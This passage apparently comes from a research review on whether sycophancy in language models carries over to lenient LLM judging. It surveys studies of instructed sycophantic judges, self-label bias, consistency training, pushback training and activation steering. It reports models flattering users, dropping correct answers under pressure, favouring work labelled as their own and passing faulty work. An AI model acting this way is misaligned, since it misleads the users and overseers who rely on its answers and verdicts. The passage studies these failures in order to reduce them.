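Researchers can use instructions, rather than training, to make a judge more sycophantic and then check whether its decisions get worse. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried this with debates between models in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. Two or three models argued over a multiple-choice question for five rounds, and then a judge, either Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, picked one debater's answer.

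The judge's standing instructions set its sycophancy at one of eight levels. These ranged from insisting on correct answers even when that meant disagreeing with the debaters (level 1) to pleasing the debaters even if that made its judgments less accurate (level 8).

Accuracy changed little across the levels. It stayed at around 86–87% on everyday-knowledge questions in two of the line-ups, and was also fairly flat on a harder academic set. Yao and colleagues conclude that a moderate or fixed level is good enough.

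The set-up gave sycophancy little chance to harm judging, so this result is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The judge was told to please the debaters, but it could not please both when they disagreed, so the instruction didn't favour either answer. Often the judge also had no right answer to choose over a wrong one. In two-model debates on the academic set, run without a judge, about 10% of questions began with only one debater right and ended without agreement on the right answer. About 62% of the debates that began with only one debater right ended this way, which implies that only about one question in six began with such a disagreement.

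More importantly for leniency, the study measured accuracy rather than false accepts. The judge had to endorse one of the debaters' answers, so when every debater was wrong, it endorsed a wrong answer at all eight levels. A more informative study would have the judge pass or fail a single answer under each of the eight instructions, so that an agreeable judge could side with the answer's author by passing it. The study would then report the judge's true positive and true negative rates.

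Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.639 between how often a judge sided with a wrong answer and how much it seemed to echo the debaters. GPT-5-mini scored the echoing, and its instructions described sycophancy partly as putting agreement ahead of "correct judgment", so a wrong choice could by itself raise the score. If the correlation was calculated across the study's seven line-ups of debaters, it is also too weak to be statistically significant.

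### When the prompt names an author

A grading prompt with no user can still contain a social cue, such as a note about who produced the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of such notes on ten models. To keep judges from recognising their own prose style, the study had each model choose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The judges then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

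After each judge had scored selections without labels, the researchers matched its own selections with others it had rated about equally. They then presented both as "your own selection" in some runs and as the work of "another language model" in others. The "your own selection" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher average scores under that label.

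Much of this difference came from harshness toward work labelled as another model's. Averaged over the ten judges, the "other" label lowered scores by about 0.28 points compared with no label, while the "own" label raised them by about 0.15. Among individual judges, GPT-5.5 penalised work labelled as another model's but gave no bonus to work labelled as its own, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 gave the bonus without the penalty.

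The effect also depended on the criterion being scored. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals scored on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, whereas a general increase in approval would have raised all three.

This is good evidence that judges respond to social cues as well as to the work. It is weaker evidence about leniency, because the story selections had no correct score to show whether the higher or the lower rating was more accurate. The labels also named a model, not a user whom the judge might favor. Sharma and colleagues' finding that assistants praise a user's own poem more warmly bears more directly on whether judges favor users.

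Anti-sycophancy training might reduce label effects of this kind if it taught a model to disregard who made something, as the separate-mechanisms account would predict. But a developer can often delete the label instead.

### Comparing sycophancy and leniency across models

No study appears to have reported a strong correlation across models between how readily a model gives way to users and how much bad work it passes as a judge. Such a correlation would be easy to take as support for the shared-parameter hypothesis.

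*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) has one of the closest designs to a test of this question. Ten models each wrote five replies to each of 20 people's accounts of conflicts at work or in their personal lives. The same ten models then rated the replies on a six-item scale of apparent sycophancy, with items such as whether the assistant "over-validated my perspective". The design measures how sycophantic a model's own replies are separately from how severely it rates replies, so one could test whether the two are correlated. But a model that rates flattery mildly won't necessarily pass faulty code, and the study includes no work with known faults.

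In a rough calculation from Kim and Khashabi's figures, models that were more pliable in chat also tended to be more pliable as judges. Across the eight models, the rates of giving up correct answers in the two settings have a correlation of about 0.78, though with so few models the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.16 to 0.96. Both rates also come from the same questions and rival arguments, so a model that couldn't follow an argument would do badly on both.

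Differences in capability could produce a similar correlation between sycophancy and leniency. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions with and without a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-5 followed the claim 4% of the time, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, followed it 94% of the time. The rate was 69% for the version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 36% for the one with 14 billion. Stronger models also tend to catch more bad work, as in Sun and colleagues' comparison of judges of agents.

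The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose capability has a correlation of −0.7 with sycophancy and also −0.7 with leniency. Sycophancy and leniency would then correlate at (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49 even if nothing else connected them. Researchers can adjust for this with a partial correlation, where S is sycophancy, L is leniency and C is capability:

r(SL, given C) = [r(SL) − r(SC) × r(LC)] / √{[1 − r(SC)²] × [1 − r(LC)²]}

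If the observed correlation were 0.60, the adjusted figure would be (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22. With 30 models, a correlation that small would be hard to distinguish from zero, particularly since models from the same company are not independent.

The result would also depend on which sycophancy test is used. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices such as what to name a cat. Compared with a neutral question, ending the question with "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average, while saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking raised it by 24. The two effects correlated at only 0.29 across models, so a model could rank as highly sycophantic on one test and not on the other. Parikh also found that newer models resisted "right?" more under one wording of the question, but could not separate the effect of release date from that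 of capability.

Sycophancy scores can also depend on which LLM judge assigns them. In *Pander Score* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored the same outputs, and on one part of the test GPT-5.4-mini gave every model a higher sycophancy score, by 6 to 34 points. The models' ranking was stable, so a correlation could still be detected if one judge scored all of them. Letting each model score itself would be unsafe, because its severity as a judge would affect both measurements. Parikh avoided LLM judges on the grounds that a judge would share the trait under study, an untested assumption that is close to the shared-parameter hypothesis.

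Comparing models can't settle whether giving way to users and being a lenient or pliable judge depend on shared parameters, because models differ in too many ways at once. The two behaviours could be correlated without shared parameters, even after every adjustment. For example, a company that removes flattery from its training data may also remove careless grading, and its models would then improve on both measures through separate mechanisms. The correlation could also be weak despite shared parameters, because extra training on grading could make a judge strict without changing how it behaves with users.

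## Does fine-tuning against opinion-following or pushback carry over to judging?

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports the fine-tuning result closest to a direct test. Its addition task sometimes rewarded models for marking a user's wrong answer as correct, and its method cut these wrongful passes by more than half. But the method trained the model on the verdicts, so the result doesn't show that training against sycophancy in conversation carries over to grading.

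The method adds a label to the prompt that indicates how permissive the evaluator is. Models trained with accurate labels wrongly passed 21.6% of answers and were 73.8% accurate, compared with 47.9% and 51.5% for models trained on the same rewards without them. The untrained model's wrongful passes (47.4%) and accuracy (52.6%) add up to 100%, so the wrongful-pass rate appears to be a share of all answers, and all of that model's errors appear to be wrongful passes. By the same arithmetic, other errors made up 4.6% of answers with accurate labels and 0.6% without. The models trained with accurate labels therefore got better at telling right sums from wrong ones, instead of just failing more answers.

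Three of the nine training runs stayed about as lenient as before. Wrongful passes rose again when the label implied a permissive evaluator, so the models had learned to adjust their leniency to the evaluator rather than apply a stricter standard everywhere. One-digit sums are also easy to check, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would judge work whose faults are hard to find.

Other methods train models on questions and conversations. Testing these models as judges could show whether the training carries over, but only one of the studies below reports a judging task.

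### Training a model to disregard the user's opinion

In 2023, Wei and colleagues published an early method that fine-tunes a model on synthetic examples. Each one pairs a question and a user's stated opinion with the correct answer, whether or not the user agrees with it. Because the opinion doesn't predict the correct answer, the model should learn to disregard it. This only works for claims the model can already judge, and Wei and colleagues filtered out the others. If the model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct answers will look arbitrary, and training on them may teach it to guess.

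*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that this training lowered sycophancy scores by 20% on average across four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM. The test paired survey questions about language-processing research with a user's stated view. It measured opinion-following, so a model could do well on it without becoming stricter when judging a student's program.

Consistency training removes the need for correct answers. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

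1. They gave the model ordinary multiple-choice questions and recorded its replies, half with step-by-step reasoning and half without.
2. They added a sentence to each question in which the user suggested an answer, chosen at random.
3. They fine-tuned the model to give its original reply to the altered question.

Because the user's suggestion was chosen at random, it was sometimes right. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's answers to be unrelated to the suggestion, and a model trained only on wrong suggestions might have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested. They used 10,000 of these pairs, with 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and mixed in 10,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following.

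They also trained a control model on the original questions and replies, with no suggestions added, and averaged the results over eight training runs of each kind.

### The one judging task

Chua and colleagues tested the models on new questions with nine kinds of bias. For most biases, the score is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?", the score is how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The table shows the bias used in training, five of the eight others, and the average for all eight.

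| Bias | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong answer | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of two replies, when judging | 51% | 48% | 49% |
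| Average of all eight untrained biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training's effect extended beyond opinion-following. Models that had learned to disregard a suggested answer also gave in to pushback much less, and part of that drop remained after accounting for the control.

In the judging task, the model chose the better of two replies, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and then chose again with the replies in the opposite order. The original model changed its verdict 51% of the time, the consistency-trained model 49%, and the control 48%. So the anti-sycophancy part of the training had no visible effect on how often the order changed the verdict. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no explicit biasing text that the model could learn to ignore.

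Order bias is different from leniency, since a judge that chooses between two replies always rejects one. But the researchers' explanation should also apply to leniency, because an ordinary grading prompt doesn't contain a request for a passing grade.

The design of consistency training also suggests that it wouldn't reduce a judge's default leniency. It trains the model to answer as it would without the biasing cue. Suppose a judge normally rejects 25% of bad work, but only 15% when a note says that the author is proud of it. Training the judge to disregard the note would aim to raise the second figure to 25%, which would leave its default leniency unchanged. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a prompt without the bias, which doesn't exist for order bias because the replies have to come in some order. There is also no such prompt for a judge that is lenient by default.

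The test in which the user argues for a wrong answer is closer to grading. The user gave flawed reasoning and said they didn't know whether it was correct, so the model was given something like a student's faulty solution. Consistency training reduced the influence of these arguments slightly, from 67% to 59%, but their influence on the control model rose to 72%. The 13-point gap between the two trained models is the best sign in the study that the training could help a judge.

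This is still weak evidence about judging. The models only had to answer the question, which they could do while ignoring the argument, whereas a judge has to assess the work it is grading. The arguments were also always wrong, so the test can't show whether the trained model would reject good ones too.

Two other checks suggest that the model hadn't become more careful in general. Its accuracy on questions without a cue was 61.5%, about the same as the control's 61.1% and slightly below the original model's 62.9%. Its answers were also no steadier when the researchers reworded a question. If leniency comes from failing to find errors, these results give no reason to expect the model to be a better judge.

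### Newer forms of consistency training

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the method is still used, and newer versions of the method change what the model must keep consistent. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained only the rate at which the model gives the cued answer and did not constrain the wording of the reply.

Their method samples 128 replies to a question with the cue and 128 without it. If *p* is the rate of cued answers with the cue and *q* the rate without it, each reply to the cued prompt receives a reward of:

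−(*p* − *q*) × (*T* − *p*)

Here *T* is 1 if the reply gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. With *p* at 40% and *q* at 5%, a reply that gives the cued answer receives −0.21 and any other reply receives +0.14. The training therefore pushes *p* down towards *q*, and the reward is zero when they match.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B on arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on very hard exam questions. The older method reduced the influence of such arguments more than rate matching did. On cues absent from the training, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching reduced the cues' average influence on GPT OSS. The older method made GPT OSS worse on one of these cues, in which the researchers insert a wrong answer as if the model had given it, then ask the model to explain that answer.

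The older method also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer, while rate matching mostly preserved these mentions. If a note about the author raises a judge's marks, the judge is easier to correct when its explanation mentions the note than when it cites only the quality of the work.

Rate matching doesn't require a clean prompt, so in principle a developer could apply it to a judge's pass rate. They could have the judge grade each piece of work under several prompts, then train its pass rate under every prompt towards the lowest one. That would make the judge stricter on good work as well as bad, because the reward doesn't depend on which verdicts are right.

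The same problem appears in question answering. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with the original method, rate matching, and two methods that match the model's internal activity with and without the cue. They then tested the models on both correct and incorrect suggestions.

Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions that a model answered wrongly by itself, the drop in following correct suggestions minus the drop in following wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across methods. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make the models follow correct suggestions less, and this happened in every training run. Making the training targets depend on whether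 the suggestion was right mostly made the training less effective overall.

This looks like the threshold shift described earlier for judges. The models became less likely to accept suggestions, but there is little sign that they got better at distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones. The same shift in a judge would make it reject more good work as well as more bad work.

The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues always placed it before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt for testing, the two methods that match internal activity removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Rate matching on Llama was much less sensitive to position. Varying the position during training, as Chua and colleagues did, changes where the training works. But if moving a sentence within a multiple-choice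 prompt can undo most of the effect, switching from answering questions to grading essays could easily undo it too.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a small set of attention heads in the trained models. Attention heads move information between parts of the prompt, and earlier work had found that these ones carry a suggestion's influence to the answer. Resetting them to the values they had without the suggestion corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had left this mechanism in use. Even if the same heads also contributed to lenient grading, weakening their effect on suggested answers wouldn't necessarily weaken their effect on verdicts.

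### Rewarding models for holding a correct answer

Pushback training concerns what a model does after it has answered. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), scripted objections made two small models replace 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct trivia answers with wrong ones. The same objections led them to correct only about 13% of their wrong answers. At those rates, a model that is initially right more than about 24% of the time would be more accurate if it ignored all such objections.

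A developer can train a model to keep correct answers under pushback by using preference pairs, in which the preferred reply keeps the answer and the rejected one drops it, or reinforcement learning that rewards keeping it. Both methods also need some examples in which changing the answer is right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion.

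*Pressure, What Pressure?* tries to avoid this by giving the model evidence as well as pressure. Each question comes with two opposing passages of evidence, and a supposed authority always asserts the same opinion. The reward favours the answer the model gave to the same evidence without pressure, so the rewarded answer changes with the evidence. A separate penalty discourages hedging and agreement with the authority's opinion.

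When the researchers removed the separate penalty from the reward for Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model resisted pressure almost as well as with it. But its score for generic agreement, which counts hedging and agreement with the asserted opinion, was 0.287, while the untrained model had scored 0 on factual questions and 0.071 on opinion questions. So a model can learn to hold its position under pressure while becoming more agreeable in other ways, which counts against the idea that a single tendency to approve explains both giving in to pressure and agreeing more generally.

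The main results for the trained Llama 3.1 are identical to four decimal places on factual and opinion questions, which suggests a copying error. The comparison above uses the same figures as its starting point, so it may be unreliable too.

The study also measured how much more positive a model's feedback was when the user owned the text. This gap fell by 2 to 7 percentage points across five models. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 11.4 points to 4.7. With 200 items per test, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. More importantly, a model that is equally generous to everyone also has no gap, so the result is little evidence about leniency.

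The trained models did not improve on tests of whether they challenge the assumptions in a user's question, and this result may matter more for grading. *Pressure, What Pressure?* explains that these tests require questioning a premise, whereas the training taught resistance to authority. A judge often has to question premises, for instance when a proof rests on a false assumption or an agent reports a success that never happened. If judges are lenient because they accept whatever the context asserts, this kind of training doesn't seem to teach the skill they need.

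Broader training might transfer better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents devised training methods against ten faults, including giving in to a user's stated belief. The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests of each fault at once. For every fault, the model trained with the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, whereas optimising for a single test did not produce a result that generalised. This suggests testing for transfer to grading with a model trained against several forms of sycophancy, because a null result after training against only one could just reflect the narrow training.

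In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies without a separate preference model. They added a penalty whenever the model's preference for one reply over the other depended on an internal direction associated with sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data, and the models could still represent the concept internally. The method would make a judge stricter only if the same direction also affects verdicts on work when no user is involved. Researchers could check this before training by measuring how much a "pass" depends on that direction.

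### Better judgment or a firmer threshold?

The most informative recent study of pushback, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), tests both correct and incorrect challenges. Abbasloo and Cheng trained models to argue with themselves. The model answers a question, and then, in a separate context, the same model makes the strongest case it can against that answer. The model then returns to its first role, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and gives a final answer.

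The main reward is 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. A correct final answer earns 2 points if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong. The model loses half a point if it drops a correct answer, or if it starts with a wrong answer and is still wrong after a correct challenge. These equal penalties are meant to keep the model from simply sticking to its first answer.

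Abbasloo and Cheng then tested the models on 327 questions against 17 challengers, including much stronger models. The table below shows their rates, and its last two columns apply the earlier formulas, counting a switch to a correct challenge as a true positive and a switch away from a correct answer as a false positive.

| Model | Kept a correct answer against a wrong challenge | Switched to the right answer after a correct challenge | d' | c |
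|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% | 1.08 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% | 1.30 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% | 0.82 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% | 1.39 | 0.56 |

After training, both models were much less likely to change their answers when challenged, whether the challenge was right or wrong. If the two kinds of challenge were equally common, Qwen3-8B would have handled 69% of them correctly before training and 71% after, and Gemma would have handled 59% before and 72% after.

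A threshold shift alone could produce the rise in d', without any improvement in judgment, if the evidence varies more for one kind of challenge than for the other. The line through Qwen's two pairs of rates has a slope of about 0.80, and the line through Gemma's has a slope of about 0.70. Both slopes are within the range of 0.52 to 0.84 that Cacioli found for models answering factual questions.

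In a better test of this, Abbasloo and Cheng biased the untrained Gemma towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained model. The trained model's final answers were still more accurate, by 7.5 percentage points against one outside challenger and 4.4 against another. So Gemma learned something from the training about which challenges to accept, as well as a general reluctance to switch.

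### A judge that holds its verdict

Better judgment about challenges could help a judge that hears appeals, but holding firm would also protect its wrongful passes.

Suppose someone disputes every verdict of the judge in the earlier worked example, and the judge responds to challenges as Qwen3-8B did. If a verdict can only be pass or fail, a challenge to it is correct exactly when the verdict is wrong.

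| Situation | Good works passed (of 60) | Bad works passed (of 40) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one objects | 58 | 30 | 68 |
| Every verdict disputed, before pushback training | 33 | 9 | 63 |
| Every verdict disputed, after pushback training | 52 | 15 | 77 |

Pushback training makes the disputed verdicts more accurate overall, mostly because the judge stops failing good work when someone complains about it. But the judge also becomes more lenient, passing 15 bad works instead of 9. Of the 30 bad works that passed at first, 14 still pass after a correct objection, up from 5 before training.

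Real appeals would be less balanced, because students dispute fails far more often than passes. A judge that gives way easily would mostly change fails to passes, so training it to hold firm would make it less lenient. *Jagged Judges* cites an experiment in which models' accuracy fell by 5–25% after a single "Are you sure?", so this training could be useful for graders that students can argue with. Qwen's rates also come from answering questions and may not hold for verdicts.

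Most LLM judges are never challenged, so only their first verdict counts. The closest equivalent in Abbasloo and Cheng's study is the model's first answer, which barely improved. Changes in first answers account for 1.3 of the 12.3 percentage points that Qwen3-8B gained in accuracy after a challenge. For Gemma, they account for 0.5 of 15.4 points, and that 0.5 is not distinguishable from zero. If grading followed the same pattern, a judge trained this way would still pass about 30 of the 40 bad works when no one objected.

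## Does steering a model away from sycophancy change how it judges?

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with sycophancy, then push the activity the other way. They can apply the same push in a chat and in a grading prompt, so steering is a convenient way to test whether what reduces sycophancy in chat also changes grading. Wu and Henriksson (2026) came close to this test in *Persona Matters*, where they steered graders along several trait directions, including one for sycophancy. In two of their three models, none of the directions changed the average mark much, and they didn't check whether the steered marks were more accurate. Most other evidence comes from steering models in conversation or steering judges against other biases.

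### How a steering direction is made

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. To make a sycophancy direction, researchers run the model on many sycophantic answers and many non-sycophantic ones, record the activations at one layer, and average each set. The direction *v* is the difference:

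v = mean(sycophantic) − mean(non-sycophantic)

They then run the model as usual, except that at the chosen layer they replace the activations *h* with:

h' = h − αv

The number α sets how strongly they steer the model, and a negative α makes it more sycophantic. With α = 1, activations that started at the sycophantic average end up at the non-sycophantic average. Some researchers first rescale *v* to a length of 1, so values of α from different studies aren't comparable. In the studies below, α ranges from 0.1 to 2,000.

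Too large an α breaks the model. In an example from *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), Gemma 2 9B replied fluently at α = 2 but repeated one question over and over at α = 10. An LLM judge still credited the broken reply with the behaviour the steering was meant to produce. The same mistake could occur in a study of grading. If a steered judge stops producing usable verdicts and the researchers count everything except a clear "pass" as a fail, the judge will look stricter.

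### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, made directions for three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement meant repeating a user's wrong claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. Genuine agreement meant repeating a correct claim, and sycophantic praise meant flattering the user ("You are brilliant"). The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, and the researchers kept only those the model answered correctly when no user had suggested an answer. They independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply contained praise.

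They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Pushing the activations along one direction moves them along another by the distance pushed times the cosine, so at layer 25 a push against sycophantic agreement moves them only about 7% as far against genuine agreement.

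Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three models along each direction and measured all three behaviours, because later layers could still combine directions that are separate at layer 25. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3-30B along the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and changed neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points. Steering Llama along the praise direction was less selective, changing praise by 38.8 points and one of the agreement behaviours by 7.9.

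These results suggest that steering a model against agreement would leave its praise largely unchanged, and perhaps its generous marks too. The effect on marks is less certain because the praise in these experiments was aimed at the user and inserted into the replies by the researchers. A generous mark is about a piece of work, often by someone the model knows nothing about, and may not depend on either the agreement direction or the praise direction.

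A pass/fail verdict may be more like agreement than praise. Marking "18 − 12 = 5" as correct is much like sycophantic agreement, and marking "18 − 12 = 6" as correct is much like genuine agreement. If the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement stay separate in a grading prompt, steering against the sycophantic one should make the judge reject more bad work without rejecting more good work, which would make it the "sharper" judge described earlier rather than the "shifted" one.

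This may not work for most lenient judges. The models in the experiment knew the right answers, but a judge that passes a faulty program because it missed the bug doesn't know its verdict is wrong, so its activations may look just like those for genuine agreement. Also, because of the filter on questions, the models showed almost no sycophantic agreement before steering, so the main experiments increased it instead of reducing it. On harder questions without the filter, steering along sycophantic agreement still changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other.

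Many sycophancy directions don't separate these behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that a direction made from mixed examples overlaps with every behaviour in the mix, so steering along it can shift several at once. If this made a judge stricter, the cause could be the overlap, so the result would be weak evidence about whether sycophancy and leniency share a mechanism. Steering also affects generous feedback inconsistently. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a pruning study covered in the next section, included a steering baseline that lowered average feedback positivity from 49.4 to 45.7 in Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 42.2 to 49.8 in a second model.

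### Disagreeing with true statements

Steering a model with a direction made by contrasting agreement with disagreement, regardless of which statements are true, can also make it reject true claims. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, made such a direction at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B and tested the model on both sides of each topic in separate chats, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Without steering, the model agreed 93% of the time on topics where it tended to agree with both sides, which were mostly matters of taste. Steering at α = 2 cut this agreement by about nine-tenths, but it also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by about one-seventh.

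In those chats, Buchan asked the model to talk like a friend. Buchan also tried a neutral prompt, giving the model a statement and asking whether it agreed, yes or no. With this prompt, the model showed almost no sycophancy, agreeing only 5% of the time on the topics where it had previously agreed with both sides. But steering at α = 1 lowered its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% in the friendly chat at the same strength.

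The neutral prompt closely resembles a pass/fail grading prompt. If agreeing with a true statement counts as passing good work, steering lowered the true positive rate from 100% to 70%. There were few wrongful passes for steering to prevent, because the model had agreed with fewer than 6% of the false statements even in the friendly chat. Steering could prevent more wrongful passes in a more lenient judge, but this result suggests that it would also make the judge fail a lot of good work. The evidence is thin because it covers only six factual topics and one model. On Mistral 7B, the steering barely reduced sycophancy, so Buchan couldn't run a useful test of its side effects.

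The two studies probably got different results largely because they made their steering directions differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, whereas Buchan grouped the two kinds of agreement together. Buchan found that the model's activations differed between the two kinds, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. The choice of layer may also matter, because layer 8 is early and the directions for the two kinds of agreement nearly coincided in the early layers of Qwen3-30B. A developer who wanted to steer a judge would do better to contrast undeserved passes with deserved ones than to contrast agreement with disagreement.

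### Steering against the presence of a user

The separate-mechanisms account holds that sycophancy is a response to a cue. If so, the cue may simply be the presence of a conversation partner. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that were more active when a prompt was part of a conversation than when it asked for a piece of text to be continued. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that break a model's activations into many simpler features, few of which are active at once.

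Steering against these directions reduced several forms of sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the most effective direction, Llama's score for uncritically accepting a user's account of a personal conflict fell from 0.36 to 0.22, but the rate at which it gave up correct answers under pushback fell only from 72% to 67%. Across both models, steering up or down had the expected effect, at a statistically significant level, in 112 of 120 comparisons. In versions of the models not yet trained as assistants, it did so in 4 of 64.

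In one test, the models read people's accounts of conflicts and judged whether the writer was at fault. Human readers had found the writer at fault in every account, so each "not at fault" verdict counted as an error. Steering *towards* the presence of an addressee raised the rate of these verdicts by 36.8 percentage points in Llama and 7.8 in Gemma, which means it made the models more lenient. But the person being judged was also the user. The test also had no accounts in which the writer was blameless, so it can't show whether steering made the models more willing to acquit or worse at telling who was at fault.

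Whether this matters for ordinary grading depends on what counts as an addressee. A grading prompt may not mention the author, but it usually appears in the user's turn of a chat, as a request for a verdict. Sun, Jun and colleagues found that the chat format alone was enough to affect sycophancy. If that format also makes a judge more likely to pass work, steering the judge against this direction should lower its pass rate even when the work is anonymous. They didn't test this, but anyone with access to the model's activations could.

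### Would a sceptical direction work better?

A steering direction can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't derived from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took directions from a published library of roles. Each direction is the difference between a model's average activations while playing a role and its activations as the default assistant. They added the directions for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, then gave the models 300 philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion.

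On average, the three role directions reduced the models' preference for the user's answer 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy direction in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. Their cosine similarities with that direction were all below 0.17 in absolute value, so they weren't just versions of it. The Qwen result is less impressive than it looks, because random directions at the same strength also reduced sycophancy. The role directions' effects in Qwen were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

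Steering with a sceptical direction seems more likely to make grading stricter than steering with a sycophancy direction. A model playing a sceptic is presumably critical of claims regardless of who makes them, which is what grading anonymous work requires. The sycophancy direction came from questions in which a user had revealed an opinion. However, a role's name doesn't reliably predict how its direction affects sycophancy. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian directions reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to subtract them to reduce it. Directions for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably increase sycophancy.

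Stricter grading is an improvement only if the judge can still recognise good work. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, and it stated the correct fact in all 16 replies when steered towards Skeptic or Judge. This is more encouraging than Buchan's result, but the test was easier. An AI reviewer checked whether the correct fact appeared in the reply, not whether the model accepted the claim. A steered model could answer a true claim with "I must respectfully disagree", then state the same fact and be marked correct. If it had to give a one-word verdict instead, that disagreement would fail good work. The unsteered model also got all 16 right, so the test could not show whether steering towards scepticism improves the model's judgment.

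### Steering the graders

Wu and Henriksson made directions for seven traits, including one that ran from candid to sycophantic, and used them to steer three models both ways. Each steered model marked 4,500 short answers to school science and English questions. Models imitating students had written the answers.

With marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, steering Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B along any trait shifted the average mark by at most 0.03, or about a tenth of a mark on a question worth three. Any drop from steering these models towards candour was therefore no larger than that. The shifts were larger in gpt-oss-20b, where steering away from "evil" raised the average by 0.233 and steering towards "factual" lowered it by 0.101.

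Steering towards impoliteness produced the harshest marks in Qwen3-4B, while humour did so in Qwen3-32B and factuality in gpt-oss-20b. Across the models, graders steered towards goodness or optimism tended to be generous, and those steered towards evil or impoliteness tended to be harsh. This somewhat supports the idea that a model's general warmth affects its marks, but sycophancy doesn't stand out as the trait that matters. The factuality result fits the view that lenient graders miss errors, and so does the fact that gpt-oss-20b became more generous when steered towards making things up.

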